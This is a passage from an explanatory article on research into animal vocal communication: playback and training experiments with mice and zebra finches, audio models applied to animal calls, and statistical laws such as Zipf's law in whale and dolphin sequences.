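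The team also tested whether calls differed between groups. They recorded 18,213 calls near three nests and trained a neural network to tell which nest a call came from. It was right 75% of the time. When they gave it the background noise from just before each call, it did no better than chance, so its accuracy probably did not come from differences in the nests' surroundings.

Then they tested the mice. As 23 mice basked in the morning sun, the researchers played one-minute sequences of calls from the mouse's own group, a neighbouring group or strangers, along with noise at similar frequencies. Calls from strangers sent the mice back into the nest bush in 40% of trials. Calls from neighbours made them more watchful but did not make them retreat, and calls from their own group caused no significant change. (The strangers' calls came from captive mice, and the researchers could not rule out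 that those mice were more or less agitated than the wild ones.)

The mice thus responded to the difference between groups, which the list of five call types leaves out. It is still unknown whether they also divide their calls into flat, up, down and so on, because the playbacks did not compare one type with another.

### Asking zebra finches to sort their own calls

In September 2025 Julie Elie, Frédéric Theunissen and colleagues published an experiment in Science that tested zebra finches on their species' whole repertoire of calls. Elie had spent years cataloguing those calls. According to Robert Sanders of UC Berkeley, she followed wild zebra finches in Australia as a graduate student and later recorded captive ones in the laboratory. She noted what the birds were doing when they gave each call and how others reacted, and sorted the calls into 11 types.

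Ordinary playback would have been a poor way to test all 11. If a call means something like "stay where you are", a bird will do nothing whether or not it understands. Elie and colleagues instead gave the finches a task in which they answered by waiting or pecking.

Tel Aviv University's *Do Zebra Finches Understand Meaning?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a finch pecked a button to hear about six seconds of one call type. Each day, only one type earned seeds, and only if the bird let the recording play to the end. The quickest way to get food was to wait through that type and peck again to skip the others. The researchers drew the recordings from about 8,000 calls by more than 30 birds and rarely repeated one exactly, so memorising recordings would not have helped.

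Beckwith reports in *Zebra finches categorize their vocal calls by meaning* that twelve finches did better than chance with every call type over 73,329 trials. A news account, *Zebra finches reveal a new level of vocal intelligence* (2025), adds that they applied what they had learned to unfamiliar callers. When the researchers reversed the rule for new callers, the birds at first kept to the old rule and adjusted slowly, as one would expect if they had learned to listen for a type of call rather than particular voices.

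The sorting alone is not enough to support Elie's remark to Sanders that the birds were in effect saying, "Yes, these are my words," because an animal can learn to separate sounds that it would never bother to separate in ordinary life. The birds also had no chance to propose categories of their own. Specialists disagree about whether two soft calls, the "tet" and the "stack", are one type or two. *Detailed temporal structure of communication networks in groups of songbirds* reports that Elie and colleagues argued for one, because finches use both in very similar circumstances, while others had counted two. A task that rewards tets in general cannot settle this, because a bird can succeed whether or not it hears two kinds.

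### What the finches' mistakes revealed

The finches' mistakes are better evidence, because nobody trained the birds to make them. If finches sorted calls by sound alone, they should mostly confuse calls that sound alike, but if they also grouped calls by use, they should also confuse calls that serve similar purposes but sound different.

Both happened, but use mattered more. The tet is a quiet call that finches exchange when they are close together. The distance call is a loud honk from females, or a "pitchiou" from males, that they use when they can't see each other. The two sound very different, but both help birds keep in touch, and the finches sometimes confused them. The alarm call, a repeated "thuk", sounds much like the tet, but they seldom mixed those up. (Tel Aviv University says they never did.)

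The team compared two maps of the 11 call types. They based the first on a classifier's measure of how similar the calls sounded. On the second, two types lay close together if the finches often confused them. Calls with similar uses lay closer together on the birds' map than on the acoustic one, which the researchers called a "semantic magnet" effect. Salis and colleagues likewise report that similarity in meaning explained the errors better than acoustic distance did.

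People inferred the "meaning" of these calls from behaviour. *Sparse ensemble neural code for a complete vocal repertoire*, a study of how finches' brains respond to the calls, states that human observers defined the call types by the situations in which birds gave them and by how similar the calls seemed. The researchers then placed types with similar uses in broader groups, such as contact calls and aggressive calls. Finches that confused calls with similar meanings were therefore confusing calls that people had seen finches use in similar ways. This is still a demanding test, because the observers based their groups on social life and the birds made their errors while pecking for seeds.

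The experiment supports the claim that finches link a tet with a distance call more closely than the acoustic measurements predict. This is weaker than Theunissen's conclusion that the team had shown, "indirectly, that birds understand what they are saying", and weaker than Tel Aviv University's reference to "mental imagery". Finches might link the two calls because both make them inclined to answer, without picturing a companion or anything else.

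Some of the errors could also come from a general habit of stopping to listen to any contact call. A finch with this habit would be slow to skip contact calls whichever type earned seeds that day, whereas a finch that confuses tets with distance calls should wait through distance calls mainly on days when tets earn seeds. Because the rewarded type changed, the experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

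The most serious alternative explanation is that finches hear similarities between calls that the classifier's acoustic map doesn't show. A tet and a distance call, for example, might share a quality that is obvious to a finch but that the classifier gave little weight. Researchers could test this by training another songbird species with similar hearing on the same recordings. If those birds made the same mistakes, sound would be the more likely explanation, because finch calls have no role in their social lives.

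### Evidence that a unit is real for the receiver

Training can show that an animal can hear a difference, which is a minimum requirement for any proposed unit. Training would be a good way to settle the argument about tets and stacks. Researchers could reward one and not the other, and see whether finches learn the distinction and apply it to new callers. If the finches failed after long training, tets and stacks should probably be a single entry in the catalogue.

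Even if the birds succeeded, that would not show whether they care about the difference when they aren't rewarded with seeds. The best evidence for that is untrained behaviour, such as the finches' pattern of errors or the striped mice's retreat from strangers' calls. Similarly, vervets that had grown used to one conflict call then also ignored another, which is evidence for merging two call types that sound different.

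To test whether animals divide graded calls into types, researchers can synthesise a series of sounds that changes in equal steps from one supposed type to another. If the animals distinguish neighbouring sounds at only one point in the series, they have a boundary there, regardless of how the calls cluster on a map. If their response changes gradually along the whole series, a measure like Youngblood's will describe the calls better than a list of types.

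Where to divide a sequence into units is a separate question. Researchers can answer it, as in the babbler example, by comparing responses to the whole sequence with responses to each part alone. If AB has an effect that neither A nor B has, the sequence should be listed as a unit, even if there is a clear silence in the middle.

Researchers can't train a sperm whale to press a button for food when it hears a difference between two sounds. But they could play a whale several codas with the same timing and the same type of click until it stopped responding, then change only the type of click. A renewed response would show that whales notice the difference. A lack of response would be harder to interpret, because the whale might have heard the change and had no reason to respond.

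## What do audio models trained on speech or on many species learn?

Sinha and Chavan sorted sperm whale clicks into types using audio models that other groups had already trained. This is now standard practice because few species have enough labelled recordings to train a large model from scratch. A model that is trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks is called a foundation model. Some of the models that do best on animal calls learned only from human speech. This might mean that animal calls share some of the structure of language, or only that the features useful for describing a voice are also useful for describing a chirp.

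### Filling in hidden stretches of sound

Many of these models learn by predicting hidden parts of a recording. *State Space Models for Bioacoustics* (Tang and Baskiyar, 2025) describes one such method. A program divides a recording into 20-millisecond frames and turns each frame into a list of numbers. K-means then groups the frames into numbered clusters. The program hides some of the frames, and the model predicts each hidden frame's cluster number from the sound around it.

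The first clusters come from MFCCs, a standard short summary of a sound's spectrum. Once the model has learned something, the researchers cluster its own internal representations instead and train it again on these better targets. In both rounds, training reduces the loss

L = − Σ log p(z<sub>t</sub> | X̃, t),

where the sum runs over the hidden frames, z<sub>t</sub> is the correct cluster for frame t, and X̃ is the recording with its gaps. A frame adds about 0.1 to the loss if the model gave the correct cluster a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. To lower the total, the model has to learn regularities such as how a rising whistle usually continues. Nothing in the formula refers to what the animals were doing or who was listening.

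HuBERT, a speech model from 2021, learns this way. An earlier model, wav2vec 2.0, learns its own list of codes, called a codebook, and has to pick the correct code for each hidden stretch from a set that includes wrong ones.

To find out what a trained model has learned, researchers usually freeze it, which means they stop adjusting it. They run labelled calls through it, average each call's embeddings over time, and train a simple classifier to identify, for example, the caller from those averages. If the classifier works on held-out calls, the embeddings already contained the information in an accessible form. The results can depend heavily on the choice of classifier. *Multi-layer attentive probing improves transfer of audio representations for bioacoustics* (2026) notes that in speech research, using a different classifier can dramatically change how the models rank.

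### From speech models to animal models

*AVES* (Hagiwara, 2022) applied HuBERT's method to unlabelled recordings that included many animal sounds. The resulting model outperformed even models trained on labelled audio. *Introducing BirdAVES* (Hagiwara, 2024) reported that a version for birds improved on AVES by over 20% on bird tasks.

BirdNET and Perch, two widely used models, instead learned to identify species from labeled recordings, mostly of birds. BioLingual learned to match animal sounds with more than a million captions. Robinson, Miron and colleagues (2025), in *NatureLM-audio*, connected an audio model to a large language model so that a user can ask in English about a recording. Such a model can attach words to a call, but the words come from people's descriptions of animals.

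*AVEX* (Miron, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training such models on 26 datasets, with tasks that included identifying species and individuals. The best results came from self-supervised training followed by training on labels, with a mixture of animal and general sounds. Models described as trained on animal sounds are often trained mainly on birds. The animal recordings in *AVEX*, for example, included 10,416 hours of mostly bird sounds from one online collection and only 27 hours from a database of marine mammals.

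*MetaPerch* (2026), a newer Perch model, learns from the information that accompanies recordings. Its predecessor, Perch 2.0, had to predict which recording a sound came from. MetaPerch drops that task, partly because a model may solve it by picking up facts about the recording itself, which makes it hard to tell what each kind of accompanying information adds.

### Speech models against animal models

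*Neural Representations, Natural Connections* (Arias-Vergara, Hauer and colleagues, October 2026) tested 15 frozen models on animal calls. Seven were trained on speech, in English or in many languages, and four were trained to recognise human speakers. Three, including two from the AVEX project, were trained on animal sounds, and the last, BEATs, on general audio. The recordings came from 16 male rock hyraxes (small African and Middle Eastern mammals), 33 zebra finches, 16 little owls and 10 infant marmosets. A simple classifier had to identify the caller for all four species and the type of call for all but the owls.

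The measure was unweighted average recall (UAR), which is the share of each animal's calls that the classifier got right, averaged across animals. An animal with few recordings therefore counts as much as one with many. If one bird made 90 calls and another made 10, a classifier that always named the first bird would be right 90% of the time, but its UAR would be 0.5. With 33 finches, guessing gives a UAR of about 0.03.

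| Task | Species | Best speech model's lead over best animal model (UAR) | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caller | Zebra finch | +0.119 | Yes |
| Caller | Infant marmoset | +0.086 | Yes |
| Caller | Rock hyrax | −0.019 | No |
| Caller | Little owl | −0.027 | No |
| Call type | Zebra finch | +0.036 | Yes |
| Call type | Rock hyrax | +0.006 | No |
| Call type | Infant marmoset | −0.014 | No |

Speech models were significantly better in three of the seven settings, and animal models in none. This advantage comes mostly from one model, Whisper, which OpenAI trained to transcribe speech and which was the best speech model in all three settings. Without Whisper, the speech models' lead on marmoset callers would almost disappear, because the next-best speech model scored 0.421 and the best animal model 0.415. The finch results depend less on Whisper.

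Arias-Vergara and colleagues also found that training on many languages instead of one made a difference of at most 0.04. Adding animal sounds to BEATs's training changed its results by at most about 0.03, and four of the five significant differences favoured the original BEATs. Recognising human speakers is similar to recognising individual animals, but the final output of models trained to do it scored below plain MFCCs in 26 of 28 comparisons. The earlier stages of the same models did much better, so the last step had discarded useful information.

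These models process sound in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Results depend on which layer researchers use, and a test that uses only the final layer can badly underrate a speech model. Models that take in the raw sound wave gave the best caller identification at layers between 15% and 51% of the way through. BEATs and its two animal-trained relatives, which take in patches of a spectrogram, did best between 64% and 88% of the way through. The input format seems to affect the position of the best layer more than whether the model learned from people or animals, although the raw-wave and spectrogram models also differ in other ways.

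### Recognising the bird or the recording session

A classifier can recognise a caller partly by the day's background noise or the position of the microphone. To prevent this, Arias-Vergara and colleagues used different recording sessions for training and testing wherever they could. Thirteen of the 33 zebra finches had too few sessions, so the researchers divided those birds' longest sessions into blocks. The classifier could then be trained on one part of a session and tested on another part of the same session.

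They checked how much this mattered by scoring the two groups of finches separately. The best model scored 0.581 overall, but 0.81 for the 13 birds with divided sessions and only 0.44 for the 20 birds with separate ones. Since 0.44 is still far above chance, the embeddings do contain information about who is calling. But much of the apparent success with the other 13 birds probably came from the session, either from the noise or from how the bird happened to sound that day.

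The problem was worse for the little owls, all 16 of which had too few sessions. When the researchers kept the two sets of owl recordings apart, every model's score fell by 0.19 to 0.37. The hyrax scores barely changed, and no marmoset had needed a divided session. Speech models' lead in identifying marmoset callers therefore doesn't depend on this problem. Their lead on finch call types doesn't either, because that test used birds that the classifier had not trained on.

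Another reason for caution about the marmoset results is that the researchers converted all the recordings to 16,000 samples per second, which removes every frequency above 8,000 Hz. A marmoset's long-distance "phee" call covers roughly 5,500 to 10,000 Hz. *Beyond the Baseband* (2026) calls this cutoff a critical limitation of most pretrained models. How much it matters probably varies by species. In *Crossing the Species Divide* (Cauzinille, Miron and colleagues, 2025), adding information from above 8,000 Hz did not help speech models tell individual fruit bats apart.

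### A model trained only on dolphins

Another approach is to train on a single species. Semenzin, Mustun and colleagues (2026), in *Dolph2Vec*, trained a version of wav2vec 2.0 from scratch on about 100 hours of sound from five known bottlenose dolphins at a reef in the Red Sea. The recordings contain an estimated 180,000 whistles. *Exploring bat song syllable representations in self-supervised audio encoders* (2024) had called training from scratch on non-human species infeasible because most collections of recordings were too small.

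The frozen model then classified six types of whistle, with 500 examples of each, and was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 76.3% for the version of AVES trained on animal sounds. On the harder task of finding whistles in longer recordings, it only matched the best existing model. The paper doesn't mention keeping whole sessions out of the classifier's training data, so the finch problem could have affected these figures.

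*OpenWhistle* (Mustun, Semenzin and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same team, removed that doubt. It assigned each recording session entirely to training, validation or testing. It covered ten whistle types, some rare, and used a score that averages over types and penalises both missed whistles and false identifications. The dolphin-trained wav2vec 2.0 scored 62.0 and the animal version of AVES scored 54.4. AVES scored 64.7 after further training on dolphins. Training on dolphins therefore still gave an advantage in the stricter test, though that test had only four examples of the rarest whistle type.

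These results don't contradict those of Arias-Vergara and colleagues, because neither dolphin study included a model trained only on speech. Whisper might have done just as well. The unlabelled training sound came from the same five dolphins and site as the test whistles, so the model may have learned the acoustics of the reef as well as the dolphins' sounds. The models trained from scratch also took in frequencies up to about 22,000 Hz, well beyond the usual limit of 8,000 Hz. Mustun and colleagues say the results need checking on other groups of dolphins.

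The AVEX results differ for other reasons. Miron and colleagues chose bird, animal and general-audio models as their ready-made comparisons, and their simple classifier used only the final layer, where many speech models do poorly. Many of their tasks also involved naming species, which is what the training on labels had taught. Naming a caller or a call within one species requires finer distinctions, and a model that is excellent at distinguishing finches from owls may be unable to distinguish one finch from another.

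Training on speech can also be combined with training on dolphin sounds. *Interpreting Dolphin Vocal Sequences via Multiple Sequence Alignment* (2026) further trains Whisper, a speech recognition model, to separate whistles, burst pulses, echolocation clicks and noise.

Semenzin and colleagues also found that knowing which code their model had assigned to a moment of sound reduced uncertainty about the whistle type by 0.70 bits, or 28%. An untrained copy's codes reduced it by 0.43 bits, or 17%, so over half of that information came from the network's design rather than its training. Some codes occurred mostly in one whistle type, and others occurred in several types. The researchers suggest that these codes capture pieces of whistles.

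### Models that generate calls

A model that can fill in hidden sound can also produce new sound. WhAM, a model from Project CETI, does this for sperm whales. Paradise, Muralikrishnan and colleagues (2025) started from a model trained on 797,000 music tracks. That model converts sound into a sequence of tokens, which are entries from a fixed list of short sound patterns, and learns to predict hidden tokens. The team trained it further on animal sounds and then on about 10,000 codas, roughly six hours in all.

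To make a coda, a user gives WhAM any recording. The program hides some of the recording's tokens, the model fills them in over several passes, and a decoder turns the result back into sound. The earlier network, whose results pointed to the frequency of coda clicks, could also produce codas, but not from a recording. Paradise and colleagues use the term "acoustic translation" for turning a sound such as a walrus call into a coda-like one, and stress that this does not translate meaning.

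One measure of the realism of WhAM's output was the Fréchet audio distance, which compares two collections of sounds through the average and spread of their embeddings. If each embedding were a single number, the distance would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Scaled so that the largest measured distance was 1, the distance between two separate sets of real codas was 0.21. After passing through WhAM, sounds from four other marine mammals and random digital beeps all came within that distance of real codas. A low distance therefore shows that the output resembles codas as a group, but it can't show that any one sound would make sense to a whale, since the beeps had no message to preserve.

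Five specialists also compared pairs of codas, one real and one that WhAM had made from it. They picked out the synthetic one 81% of the time by ear and 83% with spectrograms, where guessing would give 50%. In a mixed set, they mistook 36% of the real codas for synthetic ones. They said WhAM usually got the rhythm right, but some found the clicks too abrupt or the background noise unnatural. One thought the timing suited echolocation better than codas, which led the team to discover echolocation clicks in the training data. The team concedes that WhAM's codas may not yet be good enough for playback to whales.

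GmSLM, a model of marmoset calls, is closer to a language model. In *GMSLM*, Sternberg, London and colleagues (2025) took a HuBERT model trained on English audiobooks, trained it further on recordings from a marmoset colony, and used it to turn sound into a sequence of units, each one of 50 kinds. A second model learned to predict the next unit from the ones before, as a text model predicts the next word. A third turned the units back into sound. By the Fréchet measure, the generated calls were about as close to real calls as were real calls that had been converted to units and back.

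To test whether the model had also learned anything about sequences, the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to real and altered recordings. It rated the real recording as more probable in 85% of cases when they shuffled the order of the calls, 80% when they joined halves of two different recordings, and 90% when they played the sound backwards. In 56 exchanges between known marmosets, it rated the real reply above a reply from a different caller 72% of the time, and above a reply addressed to a different marmoset 65% of the time. Guessing would give 50% in every case.

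GmSLM has therefore learned something about how marmosets take turns, but a model can continue a sequence well without information about what it means. Suppose call B follows call A 80% of the time in a set of recordings. A good model will predict B after A with a probability of 0.8. It will do so whether A means "where are you?" and B means "over here", or A is a breath in and B a breath out, because the prediction depends on the order of the sounds, which is the same in both cases.

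The model's units aren't like words either. Sternberg and colleagues found that the units only weakly matched the call types people had labelled, and that keeping repeated units to preserve each sound's duration improved the model. They conclude that what a unit conveys, if anything, depends on its length and the surrounding sound.

*Behavior-Conditioned Animal Vocalization Generation* (Deng, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that produces a call from an English description, which is closer to what many people imagine a translator does. The researchers collected 31,191 recordings of 42 categories of call from six species, including hyenas, meerkats and zebra finches. For each category, they summarised what biologists had written about when animals use it, then used GPT-5.6 to turn the summary into hundreds of descriptions. They trained a sound generator on recordings paired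 with descriptions of the same category.

A separate classifier assigned 62% of the generated calls to the intended category, compared with 89% of real recordings. When the researchers swapped in a description of another category, the output usually shifted towards that category. But each description applied to a whole category, and nobody had noted what each animal was doing when it called. The English descriptions came from biologists' existing interpretations, so the model can't reveal a meaning they missed, and the same is true of any classifier trained on human labels. Deng and colleagues likewise say their results support the claim that the model responds to categories, but not that it understands behaviour.

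### Shared acoustics or shared language

Models trained on speech can also classify sounds that have nothing to do with language. Cauzinille and colleagues tested three of these models on 11 datasets. One identified mosquito species with 79% accuracy, against a chance baseline of 35%. Another sorted environmental and animal noises into 50 kinds with 81% accuracy, where chance was about 2%. Shared linguistic structure can't explain the mosquito result, because mosquitoes make the sound with their wings. Cauzinille and colleagues also found no sign that the models did better on animals more closely related to people, though they caution that the datasets are hard to compare.

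Models with little or no exposure to speech do well too. The general-audio model BEATs matched or beat its animal-trained relatives in most of Arias-Vergara and colleagues' comparisons, and had the highest score of all on little owls. In Paradise and colleagues' tests, BirdNET's embeddings identified a sperm whale's family 93% of the time and WhAM's only 71%. Further training on whales had not made WhAM's embeddings noticeably more useful for such tasks than those of the music model it started from. If music and birdsong prepare a model for codas, the benefit of speech hardly needs a linguistic explanation. (The families may also differ in how and when people recorded them.)

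In speech models, early layers tend to represent properties such as pitch and the resonances of the vocal tract, middle layers the sounds of speech, and later layers words and meaning. Cauzinille and colleagues got their best results from fairly early layers, and performance fell in the deeper ones, which also fits a transfer of acoustic features. A result from Arias-Vergara and colleagues weakens this evidence. They found that the best depth varied with the input format, and Whisper, their strongest model, did best at intermediate depth.

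Some of the transfer doesn't require training, because passing sound through a large network is useful in itself, as it was with the untrained dolphin codes. In Cauzinille and colleagues' tests, a HuBERT network with random weights scored about 10 percentage points above chance, though most of the trained models' success came from training.

Models also preserve some acoustic features better than others. *Beyond task performance* (Nolasco, Cauzinille and colleagues, 2026) tried to recover 88 standard acoustic measurements from the embeddings of six models. Loudness features had an R² of 0.76 and pitch features only 0.33, where 1 is perfect recovery and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. Yet pitch was among the most useful features for telling bird species and individual dogs apart. The low pitch score may partly reflect how hard it is to measure pitch in animal recordings. Still,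 a researcher who sees no difference between two calls in a model's embeddings should check whether the model discards the relevant feature.

None of this rules out shared linguistic structure. Most of these tests use single calls or short clips and average each one over time, which removes most of the information about order, and identifying a caller requires no grammar. Order has mattered somewhat where researchers have tested it. When Semenzin and colleagues scrambled the order of moments within each dolphin whistle, accuracy fell from 82.0% to 75.1%. But that order is part of the whistle's melody, so the drop doesn't show that whistles have grammar.

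The marmoset exchanges come closer to testing whether knowledge of speech helps with conversation. Sternberg and colleagues repeated the tests on them using units from a HuBERT model trained only on human speech, and trained a new sequence model on marmoset recordings converted into those units. The new model picked the real caller 60% of the time. It picked the marmoset the reply was for 51% of the time, which is about chance.

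## Do Zipf's law and sequence statistics show that a system resembles language?

GmSLM, the marmoset model, learned a good deal about the order of calls without learning what any of them means. Long before such models, biologists studied the frequency and order of calls with statistics they could calculate by hand. Several of these statistics come from research on human language, and animal calls often show the same patterns, so news stories report that whales obey the rules of human speech. How much a match tells us depends on what else shows the same patterns.

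### The laws and their formulas

The linguist George Zipf popularised two patterns in the first half of the twentieth century. For the first, known simply as Zipf's law, rank the words of a text from most to least common. The word at rank r then has a frequency of about

f(r) = C / r<sup>α</sup>,

where C is a constant and α is close to 1. If the commonest word makes up 6% of the text, the second makes up about 3% and the third about 2%. With logarithmic scales on both axes, the graph is a straight line with a slope of −α. Arnon, Kirby and colleagues (2025), in *Whale song shows language-like statistical structure*, note that most studies of animals have found a fit only to a more curved version, Zipf–Mandelbrot, which replaces r with r + b. The extra parameter lets it fit a wider range of data.

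Zipf's law of abbreviation is the tendency for more common words, such as "the" and "of", to be shorter. Researchers test for it by checking whether a unit's frequency correlates negatively with its length.

Menzerath's law concerns wholes and parts: the longer a sequence, the shorter its elements. A simple version is

y = a·n<sup>b</sup>,

where n is the number of elements, y is their average length and b is negative. If b is −0.2, doubling the number of elements shortens each one by about 13%. The usual explanation, as Liao, Ilmanen and colleagues (2026) put it in *Investigating Menzerath’s law in crows and humans during cued vocal ‘counting’*, is that shortening the elements of a long sequence saves effort without losing information.

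Entropy measures how unpredictable a signal is. If call i makes up a share p<sub>i</sub> of all calls, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log₂ p<sub>i</sub>.

If an animal has four equally likely calls, their entropy is 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions always identify the next call. If the shares are instead 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits, because the next call is slightly easier to guess when one call is so common.

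Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about the next call, Y, once the previous call, X, is known:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x) Σ p(y|x) log₂ p(y|x).

If the animal always gives its four calls in the order A, B, C, D and then starts again, the entropy is still 2 bits, but the conditional entropy is zero. If each call can instead lead to either of two others with equal probability, the conditional entropy is 1 bit. The difference between entropy and conditional entropy is the mutual information, which measures how much the previous call helps in guessing the next.

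None of these quantities measures meaning. Moore cites an estimate that all human languages convey about 39 bits per second, but tossing a fair coin 39 times a second would produce information at the same rate without meaning anything.

### Dolphin whistles and messages from space

In 1999 Brenda McCowan, Sean Hanser and Laurance Doyle applied these tools to bottlenose dolphins in *Quantitative tools for comparing animal communication systems*. They sorted whistles into types by the shape of their pitch curves and plotted each type's frequency against its rank. The slope for adult dolphins was −0.95, close to the −1 typical of human languages. They also used conditional entropies to measure how much earlier whistles constrained later ones.

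Doyle worked at the SETI Institute, which searches for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence, and the group proposed using the same measures on radio signals from space. A computer could check whether a signal was organised like a known communication system, even though nobody could expect to read it. Dolphins let the group test the measures on a species that had evolved separately from people. The group described a Zipf slope near −1 as necessary but not sufficient for a language-like system.

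Ryuji Suzuki, John Buck and Peter Tyack objected in *The use of Zipf's law in animal communication analysis* (2005) that a process that communicates nothing, such as rolling a die, can produce the same distribution. The slope therefore cannot show that dolphins have anything like language, or how much they can communicate.

The psychologist George Miller had worked out the best-known example in 1957. In it, a monkey hits the 26 letter keys and the space bar of a typewriter at random, each with equal probability, and anything between two spaces counts as a word. A word starts with a particular letter one time in 26, and the next key is a space one time in 27, so a given one-letter word such as "q" makes up one in every 702 words (26 × 27). Each extra letter makes a given word 27 times rarer but multiplies the number of possible words by 26.

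| Letters | Different words | A given word occurs once in | Last rank at this length | Rank × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 702 words | 26 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 676 | 18,954 words | 702 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 17,576 | 511,758 words | 18,278 | 0.036 |

Under Zipf's law with α = 1, rank times frequency is constant, and here the product is nearly the same at the end of each row. The overall slope is −ln 27 / ln 26, or about −1.01, which is closer to −1 than the dolphins' slope. Between those points the graph has steps, because all words of one length are equally common, but making some keys likelier than others smooths them. The monkey's text also follows the law of abbreviation, since its shorter words are more common.

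Hitting keys at random can produce the Zipf curve without any message, so the curve alone is no evidence of one. This holds even though neither people nor dolphins produce their words or whistles that way.

McCowan, Doyle and colleagues replied in 2005 that they had always treated Zipf's law as a first step. A better reply came in 2012, when Ramon Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan published *The span of correlations in dolphin whistle sequences*. They found that a whistle was statistically related to earlier ones, up to two whistles back in one test and four in another. Successive rolls of a die are unrelated, as are successive words from the monkey, so the finding rules out the die as a model of dolphins. However, a dolphin that often repeated its own signature whistle would also produce such correlations.

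### Small samples look too orderly

Another problem is that entropy estimates from small samples are too low on average. For example, two tosses of a fair coin match half the time, which gives an estimate of 0 bits, and differ half the time, which gives an estimate of 1 bit. The average estimate is 0.5 bits, but the true entropy is 1 bit per toss.

Miller worked on this problem as well. With K types and N calls, the average shortfall is roughly

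(K − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

as long as N is much larger than K. For 30 equally likely whistle types and 300 whistles, that is only 0.07 bits. The trouble starts with pairs. Thirty types make 900 possible pairs, and if the whistles came in random order the entropy of a pair would be log₂ 900, or 9.8 bits. But 300 pairs can't give an estimate above log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, even if no pair occurs twice. Subtracting the estimate for single whistles, about 4.8 bits, leaves a conditional entropy of at most 3.4 bits, when the true figure is 4.9. A completely random sequence would seem to have at least 1.5 bits of structure, and longer sequences make the bias worse.

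Researchers can correct for this by comparing the real sequence with surrogates, artificial datasets that keep some properties of the recordings and destroy others. If shuffled whistles also appear to have 1.5 bits of structure, that apparent structure comes from the sample size. The choice of surrogate matters. Sinha and Chavan's stricter comparison explained away the apparent effect of the coda before last.

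### Cutting humpback song as an infant cuts speech

Male humpback whales sing long songs. A few sounds form a phrase, repeated phrases form a theme, and several themes form a song. Arnon and colleagues suspected that earlier researchers had failed to find a good fit to Zipf's law because they counted single sounds, which is a bit like counting letters instead of words in English.

To look for larger units, the researchers used a cue that human infants also use. Within a word, one syllable usually predicts the next fairly well, but almost any syllable can follow the end of a word. Using recordings of songs made over eight years in New Caledonia, they estimated how likely each sound was to follow another, separately for each year. They cut the sequence wherever this transitional probability fell to less than half of the previous one. For example, a drop from 0.95 to 0.45 gives a ratio of 0.47,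 so it counts as a boundary.

This made an average of 1,562 cuts per year. The resulting units fitted Zipf's law with an average R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight line on the logarithmic graph. Thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 gave similar results, as did two other ways of calculating the probabilities. Single sounds and the themes people had marked fitted less well.

A high R² is less impressive than it looks, because a list sorted by frequency always slopes downwards and many skewed distributions come close to a line. The comparisons with surrogates are better evidence. When the researchers shuffled the sounds within each song and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times, the real songs fitted better than any shuffled version, by 23 standard deviations. A second test kept the songs intact but moved all the cuts along by the same random number of sounds, so they no longer fell at dips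 in probability. The real cuts still did better, by 14 standard deviations. (These figures show how reliable the difference is rather than how large it is.)

The shuffled songs are random strings of sounds cut into pieces, much like the text typed by Miller's monkey, so random typing of that kind can't explain the result. The units also followed the law of abbreviation, with an R² of 0.62.

Arnon and colleagues propose that learning shapes whale song. A sequence is easier to learn when it has a few very common units and many rare ones, so songs that whales learn from one another should drift towards that pattern, as languages do. Their co-author Ellen Garland says in Scientific American's *Whale Songs Obey Basic Rules of Human Languages* that "whale song is not a language". The researchers explicitly do not claim that the units mean anything, and they leave open whether the whales notice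 them.

Experiments with people support this explanation. They also weaken the case for reading Zipf's law as a sign of language, because the participants only copied sequences and did not communicate with each other. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, Arnon and Kirby (2024) had people play a memory game with meaningless sequences, which were passed from one learner to the next. The sequences developed recurring parts with a skewed, language-like distribution. A later experiment, *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning*, started each chain of learners with random sequences. The law of abbreviation appeared in the first generation and stayed about equally strong, with an average correlation of −0.31 between frequency and length, compared with around −0.3 in natural languages.

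Music also fits Zipf's law. If the pattern is a sign of anything, it is a sign that individuals learn the sequences from each other, which is roughly how Kirby describes it. Even that depends on whether humpbacks learn their songs socially. Most specialists think they do, but Mercado (2021), in *Song Morphing by Humpback Whales*, points out that acoustically isolated populations change their songs in similar ways and that old patterns recur years later. The whales might be adjusting their songs to local conditions and inherited tendencies rather than copying new sounds from each other. If so, the Zipf-like units would need another explanation.

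### Efficiency in sixteen species of whale

In the same week, Mason Youngblood published a comparison of 65,511 vocal sequences from 16 species of whales and dolphins with 51 human languages. According to Notas Pampeanas, a news site that reprinted the journal's summary, 11 of the species followed Menzerath's law at least as strongly as human speech does. The exceptions were killer whales, North Pacific right whales, and Hector's, Commerson's and Heaviside's dolphins. Only humpback and blue whales followed the law of abbreviation, and only humpbacks did so as strongly as people.

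Youngblood told Scientific American that the laws describe how animals convey the most information with the least time and energy. The data show more directly that animals save time than that they convey information. The need to breathe alone gives an animal reason to shorten its notes in a long song, even if it sings to display its stamina.

The patterns are also not universal. One study of duetting primates is titled *Adherence to Menzerath's Law is the exception (not the rule)*. Results can also depend on which unit researchers count. *Brevity is not a universal in animal communication*, a study of small apes, cites an early study of black-capped chickadees in which calls with fewer notes were not more common, but shorter bouts of calling were. Youngblood (2024), in *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song*, addressed this problem by sorting syllables at three levels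 of fineness, and found strong evidence for all three laws. Testing several levels is a good precaution for anyone using machine-generated clusters, given how much the number of goose calls varied with the clustering method.

*Variable expression of linguistic laws in ape gesture* notes that researchers have described similar regularities in genomes and proteins. Shane Gero, the sperm whale biologist, asked in National Geographic's *What the science of baby-speak can tell us about whale songs* whether "they are simply biological laws". I think the law of abbreviation and Menzerath's law probably are. They may reveal what takes an animal effort to produce, but they are poor evidence that its signals carry meaning.

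### One sperm whale predicting another

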